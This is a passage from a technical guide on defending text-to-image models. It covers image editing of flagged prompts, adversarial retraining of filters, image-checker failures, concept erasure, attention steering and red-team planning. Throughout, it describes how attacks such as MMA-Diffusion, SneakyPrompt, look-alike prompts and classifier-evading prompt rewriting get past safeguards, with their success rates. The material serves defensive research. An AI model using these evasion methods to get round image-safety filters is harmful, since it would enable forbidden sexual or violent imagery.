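If disturbing the square with the lighthouse's lamp lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.21, that square's sensitivity is 0.09. A square of sky might score 0.01. The system sets a cut-off between the high and low scores, then blurs the squares that score above it. It never checks pictures from prompts it classifies as safe, so it would leave the lighthouse on the rocky coast unblurred.

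In the paper's main results, this removed between 96.7% and 99.7% of the nudity that NudeNet found in the original pictures. For one set of SneakyPrompt prompts, the main result was 99.5%, but a later table gives 92.8%. Blurred nudity may also be harder for NudeNet to detect than for a person. Stable Diffusion's image checker still flagged pictures from between 14% and 24% of the attack prompts as harmful.

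The paper also reports that editing pictures from flagged prompts removed 92.8% of nudity, while blocking those prompts removed only 74.5%. This can't be right if both versions flagged the same prompts, because a blocked prompt produces no picture, so blocking should remove at least as much nudity as editing.

The argument about the missing signal also has a gap, because when a prompt is flagged, an obvious edit gives an attacker more information than a refusal. The paper says that probing attacks rely on feedback from the pictures they get back. Every refusal looks the same, but an edited picture shows how the generator interpreted the rest of the prompt, and a blurred patch shows what the system flagged. An attack program could use those differences to judge whether it was getting closer.

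A seamless repair would reveal less, because the attacker couldn't tell whether the defence had edited the picture or the generator had drawn something else. The attacker would still know that the attempt had failed, which is enough for trial and error. The delay could also reveal the edit, since both Disciplined Diffusion and GuardPaint take longer when they edit a picture.

Editing helps people whose harmless prompts the system flags by mistake, because they get most of their picture instead of a refusal. The company can still record each edit as a flagged request and limit accounts with too many.

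No one has tested whether editing slows attackers down. *Disciplined Diffusion* used fixed sets of prompts, including SneakyPrompt prompts written against other defences. A proper test would run the same search attack against two versions of the system, one that blocks flagged prompts and one that edits the pictures they produce, and compare the success rates after the same number of tries.

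## Retraining filters on the attacks that beat them

A search attack also gives the defender a collection of prompts that the system should have stopped but didn't. The obvious fix is to label these prompts and train the filter on them. Researchers call this adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs made or chosen because they defeat it.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a filter's weights until its average loss over a set of labelled examples is low. The loss for one example is small if the filter is confident and right, and large if it is confident and wrong. In adversarial training, an attacker may alter each example first:

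min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ is the filter's weights, x is an example, y is its correct label and L is the loss. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker could submit. The attacker maximizes the loss by choosing the version that the current filter handles worst, and the defender minimizes that worst-case loss by adjusting the weights.

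Suppose a filter gives a forbidden prompt a 0.95 probability of being forbidden, but gives two disguised versions only 0.60 and 0.10. With the usual loss, −ln(probability of the correct label), the three losses are 0.05, 0.51 and 2.30. Adversarial training uses the version with the highest loss, so it would change the filter's weights far more than ordinary training on the plain prompt, which would hardly change them. Another disguise might then have the highest loss, so the attack has to run again after each update.

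It is usually impossible to calculate the maximum loss exactly for a neural network, so an attack program finds a bad version of the input, which may be far from the worst one. A low loss after adversarial training can therefore mean either that the filter is strong or that the attack was weak.

### Why words are harder than pixels

For pictures, the attacker's options are easy to define. They are usually all the pictures whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small amount, ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture, so the label stays correct. Pixel values also change almost smoothly, so a program can calculate whether raising or lowering each one would increase the loss.

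Many tiny changes can add up. A 224 × 224 pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple checker multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about 0.04.

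Words can't be changed gradually, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "lighthouse" to "water tower". A program can calculate which way a prompt's embedding should move, but it then has to find real text whose embedding lies in that direction. If an encoder knows 50,000 tokens and a prompt has ten of them, there are about 500,000 ways to replace one token and more than 110 billion ways to replace two. Zhang and colleagues divide the possible changes into those that alter characters, replace words or rewrite whole sentences, and including all three makes the real number far larger.

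Text also has no good equivalent of ε. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding five random characters to a prompt can change the picture considerably, while a single ordinary word can turn a forbidden request into a harmless one, so someone has to check that the label is still right after each change. Limiting the number of changed words would also be artificial, since a real attacker can submit any prompt. The relevant set is every prompt that produces the forbidden picture, and the only sure way to tell whether a prompt belongs to it is to generate the picture.

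A developer can avoid the jumps by altering the embedding directly, as if it were a picture. This is fast, but many of the altered embeddings will match no prompt that anyone could type, so the filter may become robust against impossible inputs and still miss some real attacks.

### The working loop

In practice, developers replace the formula with a cycle in which they attack the current filter, label what got through, retrain, measure how many harmless prompts the new version blocks, and attack again. They keep the old examples in the training set when they add the new ones, because a filter trained only on the latest attacks may stop recognising earlier ones.

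Testers have to consider the picture when they label a prompt. Marking a prompt as forbidden when its picture was harmless could train the filter to block harmless requests. The same prompt can produce a harmless picture once and a forbidden one the next time, so testers should generate several pictures before choosing a label.

Wang and colleagues put AEIOU, their detector inside the text encoder, through one round of this cycle. They attacked it with an adapted version of MMA-Diffusion, using a local copy of the encoder and full knowledge of the defence, and collected prompts that both passed the detector and produced a forbidden picture. The attack was slow and usually failed, so they had only 25 prompts to add. To make these count, they gave each a weight of 50 when recalculating the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. The average output for harmful prompts becomes

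μ_harmful = Σ wₖ cₖ / Σ wₖ, summed over all harmful prompts

where cₖ is a head's output for prompt k, and the weight wₖ is 50 for the new prompts and 1 for the rest. The matrix S, which measures the variation within the groups, uses the same weights.

They tested the attack on 100 target requests, with three people and an image classifier judging the results separately.

| Defence | Attack success rate, judged by people | Attack success rate, judged by the classifier |
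|---|---|---|
| A list of banned words | 75% | 79% |
| AEIOU | 28% | 31% |
| AEIOU after retraining | 6% | 7% |

A drop from 28 successes to 6 is too large to attribute to chance, although with 100 requests the true rate after retraining could be from about 2% to 13%. The prompts that still worked were also less similar in meaning to the original requests than before, so the attacker had to give up more of the request to get past the detector. A black-box attack based on SneakyPrompt had already failed on all 100 requests before the retraining, so retraining could not improve that result.

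This benefit would not have shown up on the fixed test. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the version of AEIOU trained without attack prompts detected 98.29% of the harmful prompts, and the standard version, trained with them, detected 98.33%, a difference of about three or four prompts. The standard version missed roughly 1 in 900 of MMA-Diffusion's published prompts, but the adapted version of MMA-Diffusion beat it for 28 of 100 requests. Defenders therefore need fresh attacks to measure the value of retraining.

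### What the AEIOU result leaves open

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack before and after retraining, so the result shows that AEIOU became better at resisting that attack, but not whether it became harder to beat in other ways. They also don't say whether the 25 training prompts came from the same 100 requests as the retest. If so, the detector had already been trained on disguised versions of some of the test requests.

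The weighting makes overfitting more likely. About 29% of the original pool was harmful, so a random training set of 2,000 would contain about 570 harmful prompts. The 25 new ones count as 1,250, so they make up more than two-thirds of the weight in the harmful average. A few prompts from one program may therefore largely determine what the detector treats as harmful.

The earlier example with two numbers per head shows how the weight can help or hurt. There, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.3 separated four forbidden prompts from four harmless ones. Suppose an attack prompt now gives the output (−1, 2). Its score is 1.0, so it gets through. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would also block a harmless prompt that scores 1.2. Recalculating the direction with the attack prompt included gives these results:

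| Weight of the attack prompt | Direction | Highest harmless score | Lowest score of the old forbidden prompts | Score of the attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.33, 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.56 |
| 4 | (0.22, 0.98) | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.73 |

With a weight of 1, a threshold of 0.96 catches all five forbidden prompts and blocks no harmless ones. With a weight of 4, the attack prompt scores even higher, but one of the old forbidden prompts now scores below a harmless one, so any threshold that catches it also blocks the harmless one. A good weight depends on the data, so a developer should try several and compare them on prompts outside the training set.

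Wang and colleagues don't report the false positive rate after retraining, which is the most important missing number. Some of the drop in success rate from 28% to 6% could come from the detector blocking more of everything. They also didn't run a second round, so we don't know whether the success rate would keep falling.

The attack on AEIOU needed nearly 50 GB of GPU memory, more than most home computers have, while ordinary MMA-Diffusion needed less than 10 GB. But anyone can rent a large enough GPU by the hour, so the memory requirement deters casual attackers more than determined ones.

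### Failures of image checkers

An image checker needs the same treatment, but it fails in different ways. It may recognise a lighthouse on an empty shore but miss it in a busy harbour. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how such harmless changes to a scene affect checkers. They generated 36,000 forbidden pictures in varied settings and tested several classifiers on them, including GPT-4o and Gemini. The best classifier missed 4.1% of the nude and sexual pictures, and the worst missed 36%.

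Xie and colleagues then used the failures to train a language model to rewrite new prompts so that the resulting pictures are harder to detect. The rewriting made evasion up to six times as likely. Against DALL·E 3, it raised the chance of a forbidden picture from zero to more than 50%. DALL·E 3 dates from 2023, but the failures also carried over to Google's newer image generator Nano Banana and to two video generators, Sora and Veo 3. A defender's collection of failures is therefore valuable to attackers too, and the company should restrict access to it.

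The 36,000 pictures would also make natural training data for a checker, but the study's abstract reports no result for a classifier retrained on them. The nearest measurement is older and concerns retraining on labelled pictures in general, not on known failures. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 pictures from the web and from image generators, and labelled them by hand as safe or unsafe in 11 categories.

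They found that checkers do worse on kinds of pictures absent from their training data. The scores here are F1 scores for sexual pictures, where 1 is perfect:

| Checker | Training pictures | Real-world pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 |
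| Multihead Detector | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Many of the generated pictures that the checkers misjudged looked like paintings or combined several small pictures in a grid. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, Qu and colleagues made 153 variations of 17 real-world pictures that the checkers had classified correctly, with more of an oil-painting style or more squares in a grid. Accuracy generally fell as either feature became stronger. The sample is small, but the experiment changes one thing at a time, so it is better evidence than the comparison between the two collections. Generators have improved since 2024 and their pictures may now look more like photographs, but a checker can still become less accurate whenever a new generator changes how pictures look.

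### How much retraining helped

Qu and colleagues retrained LLaVA, an open model that reads text and pictures, on 80% of their collection. For some unsafe pictures, they removed the violated category from the rules in the training instructions and set the correct answer to "safe", so that LLaVA would learn to follow the rules it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm. LLaVA had an F1 score of 0.549 on the whole collection before retraining and 0.844 on the remaining 20% afterwards.

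The gain looks much less certain on pictures from elsewhere.

| Checker | F1, same collection | Average F1, five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| A simple classifier on CLIP embeddings, trained on the collection | 0.859 | 0.703 |
| LLaVA, retrained on the collection | 0.844 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, not retrained | 0.717 | 0.789 |

The last column averages each checker's five scores. The paper's own averages, 0.752, 0.836 and 0.830, don't match those scores. On either set of averages, the classifier with the best score on familiar pictures had the worst score on unfamiliar ones. Retrained LLaVA beat GPT-4V by almost 13 points on its own collection, but by less than 3 points elsewhere. A company that tested only on pictures from the same source as its training data would have greatly overestimated the benefit, and might have chosen the wrong checker.

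Qu and colleagues also tested small pixel changes (ε = 0.01) on pictures that each checker had classified correctly. With random noise, the five smaller checkers still got at least 99.9% right. When a program took up to 100 steps to choose changes that would defeat the checker, accuracy fell to 0.3% or less for all five. The simple checker in the earlier calculation behaves the same way, because chosen changes add up instead of cancelling out as random ones do. Larger models held up better, but LLaVA's accuracy still fell to 71% on real-world pictures and 59% on generated ones.

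After retraining, LLaVA withstood new attacks of the same kind much better, getting 93% right on pictures from its own collection and 89% on a separate set of generated pictures. This is surprising, because its training data contained only ordinary labelled pictures and none altered by an attack. Learning the task properly may have moved most pictures further from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Or the attack program may no longer have been able to calculate useful changes, a problem called gradient masking, which would make the model look more robust than it is. An attack that uses only the model's answers would help to tell these explanations apart.

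Pixel attacks matter less for some products than you might expect from these numbers. A user of an ordinary text-to-image service controls only the prompt and can't edit the picture before it reaches the checker, so the scene changes that Xie and colleagues studied are a more realistic threat. Pixel attacks matter more if users can upload pictures for editing, or if a website uses the checker to screen pictures that people have already saved.

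### Four ways for retraining to go wrong

The most common danger is overfitting to one kind of attack. *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025) describes a filter for prompts and images whose attack examples came from MMA-Diffusion. Such a filter may learn patterns specific to MMA-Diffusion and remain weak against prompts that a person or a language model rewrites in fluent English. An overfitted filter improves greatly on the attack in its training data but little or not at all on other attacks.

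Retraining can also make the filter block more harmless requests. If most of the new attack prompts contain meaningless strings, the filter may learn to treat unusual text as a sign of harm and block prompts that contain spelling mistakes, technical terms or other languages. Adding harmless prompts with the same features to the training data can reduce this. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they trained Latent Guard on harmless versions of harmful prompts.

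A small rise in the false positive rate can block many harmless prompts. Suppose retraining raises detection from 90% to 95% and false positives from 1% to 3%. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the new filter would catch 500 more harmful ones and block 19,800 more harmless ones. Comparing the two filters fairly means setting both to the same false positive rate before measuring detection. The harmless test prompts should again come from real users, including those who write in other languages.

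Wrong labels are harder to notice because the filter learns to reproduce them. When an automated judge supplies the labels, they depend heavily on which judge the developers choose, as *From Seed to Harvest* showed with three judges. Developers who retrain on such labels and test with the same judge will see good results even where the judge is wrong. The errors appear only when people check a random sample of pictures, including ones the judge marked as safe.

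The three researchers who labelled the UnsafeBench pictures also disagreed often. Their kappa, in the version for more than two people, was only 0.47, and they settled disputes by majority vote. With AEIOU's settings, one wrongly labelled attack prompt would count as much as 50 ordinary ones, so it makes sense to have several people check each attack prompt before giving it that much weight.

Some images can't be used in this retraining. Qu and colleagues could label their collection because it contained no images that are illegal to own, such as child sexual abuse material. A company can lawfully collect the violent or hateful images its checker missed, but it can't do the same for child sexual abuse material, so it needs other ways to train and test the checker for that category.

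Finally, the attacker can adapt to the new filter. The sign of this is that old attack prompts no longer work but new ones do. Xie and colleagues have shown how an attacker can automate this adaptation by training a model on whatever evades detection.

### Testing the retrained filter

A useful test starts by holding out entire families of attacks, so that every example of a certain kind is used only for testing and never for training. A random split doesn't do this, because it puts near-copies from the same program in both the training and test sets.

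Attack programs with different names can belong to the same family. Wang and colleagues group them by how they disguise a request. MMA-Diffusion searches for text with a similar embedding, while SneakyPrompt and JPA look for alternative wording. Ring-A-Bell and Prompting4Debugging search for prompts that still work on generators whose developers have tried to remove a subject. A company that trains on JPA and tests on SneakyPrompt is therefore not really testing against a new family. It should also hold out prompts that people wrote by hand and prompts that a language model rewrote.

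The developers then retrain the filter once for each family, leaving that family out, and compare it with the old version. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented values:

| Filter | Attacks caught, families in training | Attacks caught, held-out family | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 70% | 1% |
| Retrained, version A | 98% | 71% | 1% |
| Retrained, version B | 98% | 90% | 6% |
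| Retrained, version C | 93% | 86% | 1% |

Version A has mostly memorised the attacks in its training data. Version B may have learned something general, but it also blocks six times as many harmless prompts, so the comparison can't show which change caused the improvement. Version C is still the best candidate, even though it has the lowest score on familiar attacks. Once the developers have chosen a design this way, they can train the final filter on all the attack families.

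A filter can do well on held-out attack families and still fail against an adaptive attack. AEIOU detected unfamiliar attack programs almost as well as familiar ones, but the adaptive attack beat its standard version. The held-out prompts were all written before the filter existed, so none could be tailored to its weaknesses.

The last step is therefore a new adaptive attack on the retrained filter. The attackers should know what the developers changed and use requests that were not used in training. At least one method should differ from the attack that supplied the training data. Some of the attackers should be people, because Nasr and colleagues found that people succeeded where automated searches failed. The attackers should also run the same attack on the old filter, with the same number of tries, to check whether retraining lowered the success rate.

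The test also has to be large enough. Showing that the true success rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests without a single success, and more if any succeed.

Once developers have retrained a filter on the failures from a test, that test no longer measures how the filter handles unseen attacks, and they need new material. For tests of DALL·E 3, OpenAI used prompts from early users to reflect real use and had GPT-4 write more in areas where natural examples were scarce, such as unintended suggestive pictures. A company can refresh its tests of harmless and harmful prompts in the same way. Adaptive attacks need new work each time, so they take the most work of any part of the loop, and a company under pressure to release is most likely to skip them.

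## Hardening the generator for when the filters fail

Even after retraining, AEIOU let an adaptive attacker succeed on 6 of 100 requests. Once a prompt gets past the filter, the generator can still draw the forbidden picture, and only an image checker can stop it. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete both the filter and the checker. A defender can also change the generator itself so that a prompt that gets through produces a harmless image.

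### Erasing a subject

Concept erasure does this by retraining the network that predicts noise. ESD, a widely used method, gives the network a new target for the forbidden subject:

target = prediction without prompt − η × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A frozen copy of the original network supplies both predictions, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose a company wants to erase lighthouses and each prediction has only two numbers. At one step, the original network predicts (1.0, 0.5) without a prompt and (1.4, 0.2) with the word "lighthouse". The difference, (0.4, −0.3), pulls the picture towards a lighthouse. With η = 1, the target is the prediction without a prompt minus this difference, which is (0.6, 0.8).

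The developers then train the network to predict (0.6, 0.8) when it receives the embedding for "lighthouse". The squared error starts at (1.4 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.8)² = 1.00, and training reduces it over many pictures and noise levels. After training, the prompt changes the prediction by (−0.4, 0.3), the opposite of its original effect. Because the generator amplifies this change when it generates a picture, the word "lighthouse" pushes the picture away from lighthouses.

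Erased subjects often return because the training changes how the network responds to certain embeddings but may leave it able to draw the subject. An attack program can search for other text that makes the retrained network predict what the original would have. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested a version of Stable Diffusion from which the erasure method ESD had removed nudity. An attack called UnlearnDiffAtk brought nudity back 73% of the time.

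### Training the generator against attacks

AdvUnlearn applies adversarial training to the generator. An attack program finds a prompt that makes the generator produce the erased subject again, the developers erase the subject for that prompt too, and the cycle repeats.

A direct version of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 43% but made ordinary pictures worse. Zhang and colleagues measured the damage with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower scores are better. FID was 16.7 for the original generator, 18.2 after ESD and 26.5 after this adversarial training.

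AdvUnlearn limits the damage by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = erasure loss on the attack prompt + γ × average squared change in the predictions for ordinary prompts

A larger γ protects ordinary pictures more but leaves less freedom to erase. Zhang and colleagues also found that retraining the text encoder worked better than retraining the noise-predicting network. The retrained encoder can be moved into other generators without repeating the training.

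Being able to swap encoders easily is a weakness when the weights are open, because anyone who has them can put the original CLIP encoder back. Erasure in the noise-predicting network is harder to undo, although someone with suitable pictures could try to teach the network the subject again.

### Moving forbidden prompts to safe embeddings

Ahn and Jung present Distorting Embedding Space (DES) in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*. DES also retrains the text encoder, but it uses a target chosen in advance for each forbidden prompt's embedding instead of running attacks during training.

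For each forbidden prompt, DES finds the harmless prompt with the least similar embedding. In the table near the start, "a lighthouse at dusk" was (2, 1, 2) and "a bowl of soup" was (1, 2, −2), with a similarity of 0. If the lighthouse prompt were forbidden, DES would choose the soup. It then subtracts a multiple of the forbidden subject's direction from the soup's embedding. If that multiple is (2, 1, 2), the result is (−1, 1, −4), which has a similarity of −0.71 with the lighthouse. Training moves the lighthouse prompt's embedding towards this target. Disguised prompts with embeddings similar to the lighthouse prompt's should move too.

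Two other parts of the loss keep harmless prompts close to their original embeddings and give the forbidden word the same embedding as an empty prompt. Training takes 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and does not slow image generation.

Against fixed attack prompts, DES had an average success rate of 0.52%, compared with 1.44% for AdvUnlearn and 15.4% for ESD. Ahn and Jung also ran four attacks with full access to each defended model:

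| Attack | No defence | ESD | AdvUnlearn | DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.9% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95.8% | 60.6% | 19.7% | 18.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CCE | 35.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% | 5.8% |

The second row matters most because an attacker can choose the best attack. DES's 0.52% on fixed prompts is a poor predictor of its 18.3% in that row. The row's percentages fit a set of 142 prompts, which would mean that DES and AdvUnlearn differ by only two prompts. Both are clearly better than ESD, but the gap between them is too small to tell which is stronger.

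### Prompts for things that look alike

All of these defences start from words or prompts that name the forbidden subject. A look-alike prompt uses harmless words to describe something that looks the same when drawn, so its embedding may be far from those the defence has changed. OpenAI's testers used such prompts on early versions of DALL·E 3.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On the undefended generator, they succeeded 98% of the time for nudity and 65% for violence. AdvUnlearn reduced this to 17% and 23% without any training on look-alike prompts, so its protection carried over to a new kind of attack, but only in part. Huang and colleagues then trained AdvUnlearn on look-alike prompts as well:

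| AdvUnlearn | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on look-alikes | 17% | 23% |
| After training on look-alikes | 0% | 6.7% |

The violence result after training looks like a copying error. Its success rate, CLIP score and FID are identical to those for a different defence, ConceptPrune, on nudity. The 6.74% success rate also matches 6 of the 89 nudity prompts, but no whole number of the 121 violence prompts.

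The nudity result depends on what the judge, NudeNet, counted. Huang and colleagues set it to flag bare feet, bellies and armpits as well as explicit nudity. Before the extra training, 20 of the 26 exposed body parts it found in AdvUnlearn's pictures from look-alike prompts were feet, bellies or armpits, so at most 6 of the 89 pictures, or 7%, could have contained anything more explicit. Under a policy that allows bare feet, the improvement from training would be much smaller than 17 points.

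The test also compares a version of AdvUnlearn that the researchers downloaded with one they trained themselves, so other differences in training could have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a developer who has examples of an attack can teach the generator to resist more of the same kind. It doesn't show how the retrained generator would handle other kinds. Huang and colleagues don't report those results, so it might even have become weaker against them. Even new look-alike prompts made in the same way could still succeed about 3% of the time, although none did in 89 attempts.

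### Steering a few attention heads

Huang and colleagues' own defence, AEGIS, acts while the generator is producing the image. It relies on the idea that a look-alike prompt and an openly forbidden one start with different embeddings but must lead to similar activity inside the network if they produce similar images.

To find that activity, the researchers recorded the outputs of the attention heads in the noise-predicting network. They measured how similar each head's output for a given prompt was to its output for the anchor, a plainly worded forbidden prompt. They used these similarities to train a simple classifier to separate 60 look-alike prompts from 60 harmless ones, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful heads towards zero. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total weight.

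At each drawing step, AEGIS changes the output v of only the selected heads:

new output = v − α × ω × |v| × â

Here â is the direction of that head's output for the anchor, α is a fixed strength and |v| is the length of v. The gate ω depends on the similarity between v and â:

ω = min(1, max(0, similarity / β))

Suppose a head's output is (3, 4) and the anchor's direction is (1, 0). The output has length 5 and a similarity of 0.6 with the anchor. If the gate is fully open and α is 1, the new output is (3 − 5, 4) = (−2, 4), which points away from the anchor. Removing only the part that matches the anchor would leave (0, 4), a correction Huang and colleagues found too weak.

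In practice, they use an α of 6 for nudity and 4.5 for violence, so the push is much stronger than in the example. They also set β to 0.01, so any similarity above 0.01 opens the gate fully. The gate therefore works more like a switch than the gradual control the formula suggests.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS cut the success rate of look-alike prompts to 3% for nudity and 0% for violence. Other attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. Choosing the right heads is essential, because steering randomly chosen ones stopped nearly all attacks only by ruining the pictures.

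The results are much worse on FLUX.1, a newer generator. Look-alike prompts still succeeded 39.7% of the time for nudity and 26.3% for violence, down from 85.4% and 57.9% without the defense. The nudity comparison is rough because most of the percentages for defended versions are consistent with a set of 67 prompts, while the undefended results are consistent with larger sets.

In the same test on FLUX.1, DES cut the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts from 86.3% to 38.7%, but it gave almost no protection against nudity. MMA-Diffusion's prompts, which ask for nudity, succeeded 41.8% of the time with DES and 39.0% without it. Ahn and Jung had reported a drop from 36.4% to 6.6%. FLUX.1 has more than one text encoder, and Ahn and Jung retrained each of them. The rerun may have replaced only one, which could explain the gap, but so could other differences in setup. A company should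 measure DES on its own generator before relying on either result.

### An adaptive attack with the wrong goal

Huang and colleagues also tested AEGIS against an attacker with full knowledge of the generator and the defence. The attacker changed the embeddings of a few tokens at the end of each prompt, aiming to keep the selected heads from resembling the anchor while keeping the prompt's embedding close to the original. The researchers tried different balances between these two goals, and the attack's success rate stayed near zero.

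This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attack was never rewarded for producing the forbidden picture. It used closeness to the original embedding as a substitute, and its prompts drifted further from the original as it put more weight on avoiding the heads. An attacker could easily avoid the heads by asking for something harmless. This search didn't find a way around AEGIS, but a search that rewarded producing the picture might.

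A better test would run the whole defended generator during the search and reward prompts whose pictures contain the forbidden subject. It would also run the resulting prompts without AEGIS. If they failed there too, their failure would not be evidence that AEGIS works.

### A learned embedding with a gate

*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds learned embeddings in front of the prompt. Each acts like an invented word that steers the generator away from one kind of forbidden content. The researchers trained four, for sexual, violent, political and disturbing pictures.

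The training data were 572 forbidden prompts, each with a harmless version written by a language model. For each pair, training compares three noise predictions: for the forbidden prompt, for its harmless version, and for the forbidden prompt with the defensive embedding added. The loss is

max(0, distance to harmless − distance to forbidden + M)

Both distances are squared and measured from the third prediction. If the squared distance is 0.5 to the harmless prediction and 0.3 to the forbidden one, and the margin M is 0.4, the loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6. The loss falls to zero once the squared distance to the harmless prediction is at least 0.4 less than the squared distance to the forbidden one. A second term helps keep the embedding from changing pictures for harmless prompts.

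The balance between these terms matters a lot. In one experiment with sexual prompts, a weight of 0.1 on the safety term left 66.5% of the pictures unsafe. A weight of 0.8 reduced that to 1%, but ordinary pictures matched their prompts much less well.

PromptSafe therefore adds a gate, a small classifier that scores each prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the defensive embedding by this score, so a prompt that scores 0.07 gets only 7% of it. With the gate in place, the share of unsafe pictures from forbidden prompts fell from 38.2% to 2.4%, averaged over the four subjects.

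Jing and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, both on a version that let through 6.25% of unsafe pictures, not the headline 2.4%:

| Test | Unsafe pictures | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptive attack | 6.25% | 26.10 |
| Attack on the embedding's training | 9.13% | 26.16 |
| Attack on the gate | 11.00% | 24.59 |

A higher CLIP score means a picture matches its prompt better. The first attack interferes with noise predictions while the developers train the defensive embedding. A user who can only type prompts can't do this, so the result matters more for the security of the training process than for jailbreaks.

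The attack on the gate is closer to what a user might attempt, although it altered the embedding directly and may have produced embeddings that match no real text. It reduced the share of forbidden prompts that the gate caught from 99% to 70%. The average toxicity score of these prompts fell from 0.99 to 0.59, so the system still applied more than half of the defence on average. This may explain why the share of unsafe pictures didn't rise further. This attack was designed only to fool the gate, and one that also searched for the forbidden picture could do better.

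PromptSafe's gate is itself a prompt filter, so PromptSafe can fail on the same prompts as the filter in front of it. A look-alike prompt in harmless words might pass both. A defender should check whether prompts that fool the main filter also fool the gate.

### The cost to ordinary pictures

Each defence also changes some pictures that don't break any rules. The table shows FID and CLIP scores before and after adding each defence. It also includes scores for TIFA, a test made up of questions about each picture, such as how many objects it contains and what colour they are. Higher TIFA scores are better.

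| Defence | FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.57 → 17.75 | 26.46 → 25.30 | Not reported |
| AdvUnlearn | 16.57 → 18.94 | 26.46 → 23.82 | 76.3 → 63.1 |
| DES | 16.57 → 15.44 | 26.46 → 25.52 | 76.3 → 71.6 |
| AEGIS, for nudity | 68.58 → 68.99 | 30.85 → 30.21 | Not reported |
| PromptSafe | Not reported | 26.56 → 26.30 | Not reported |

The FID and CLIP scores for the first three defences come from Ahn and Jung, and those for AEGIS and PromptSafe come from their own developers. Only the changes within a row are meaningful, because the teams used different tests. For example, Huang and colleagues calculated FID from 1,000 prompts, while Ahn and Jung used 10,000, and smaller samples give higher FID values.

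DES improves the generator's FID but lowers its TIFA score, by 6% overall and by 13% on questions about food, according to *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). FID doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt, and a CLIP score can be higher for a picture with the wrong number of objects than for a correct one.

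Yousaf and colleagues think these errors arise because retraining the encoder moves the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together. They found that DES reduced the embeddings' spread, measured as the average squared distance from their mean, to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. The retraining also changed which prompts were most similar to one another. If "two boats" and "three boats" get nearly the same embedding, the generator has less information about how many to draw.

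The link between squeezing and errors is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested a remedy. They added two penalties to DES, one for reducing the spread and one for disturbing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, almost as high as the undefended generator's 76.3, while attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. This makes their explanation more convincing, though they were testing their own method and the result needs independent confirmation.

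Covering more subjects can further reduce picture quality. When Ahn and Jung extended DES from sexual content to violence, hate and other subjects, its FID rose from 15.44 to 19.10 and its CLIP score fell from 25.52 to 24.90. The picture quality reported for one forbidden subject may therefore not hold for a company that forbids many.

AEGIS and PromptSafe don't retrain the text encoder, so they should avoid the squeezing, but their evaluations could have missed wrong counts or colours in the pictures. AEGIS also raises the time per picture from 3.1 to 4.0 seconds, while PromptSafe adds no measurable delay.

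Harmless pictures that resemble forbidden ones need a separate test. Huang and colleagues tried prompts such as a chef chopping tomatoes and a mannequin in beige clothing. AEGIS had the highest CLIP scores of all the defences, but the test used only five prompts for each subject. A company should test hundreds, and have people check that the images still show what the prompts describe.

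## Running a red team before and after release

AEGIS, AdvUnlearn and the filters in front of them were tested separately, but a user faces all of a product's defences at once. A red team attacks the whole product before and after release to find failures before other people do. Much of the work is record-keeping. If a tester saves a forbidden picture without noting the prompt, the settings and the number of failed tries, engineers can't reproduce the failure and managers can't tell how common it is.

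### Scope and harm list

The team starts by writing down what it will attack, including the chat model and its instructions, the filters and every cut-off, because a single setting can decide the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who work at the AI security company White Circle, trained an attack program against an open generator with a lenient moderation cut-off, and 13.0% of its pictures broke the nudity rule. When they changed only the cut-off, making it stricter, the program's score fell to zero. A team that tests a build with looser filters than the released one may therefore collect failures that no customer could reproduce. If the test build is stricter, the team may miss real failures. OpenAI's developer interface offers a default moderation level and a much more permissive one, and each needs its own test.

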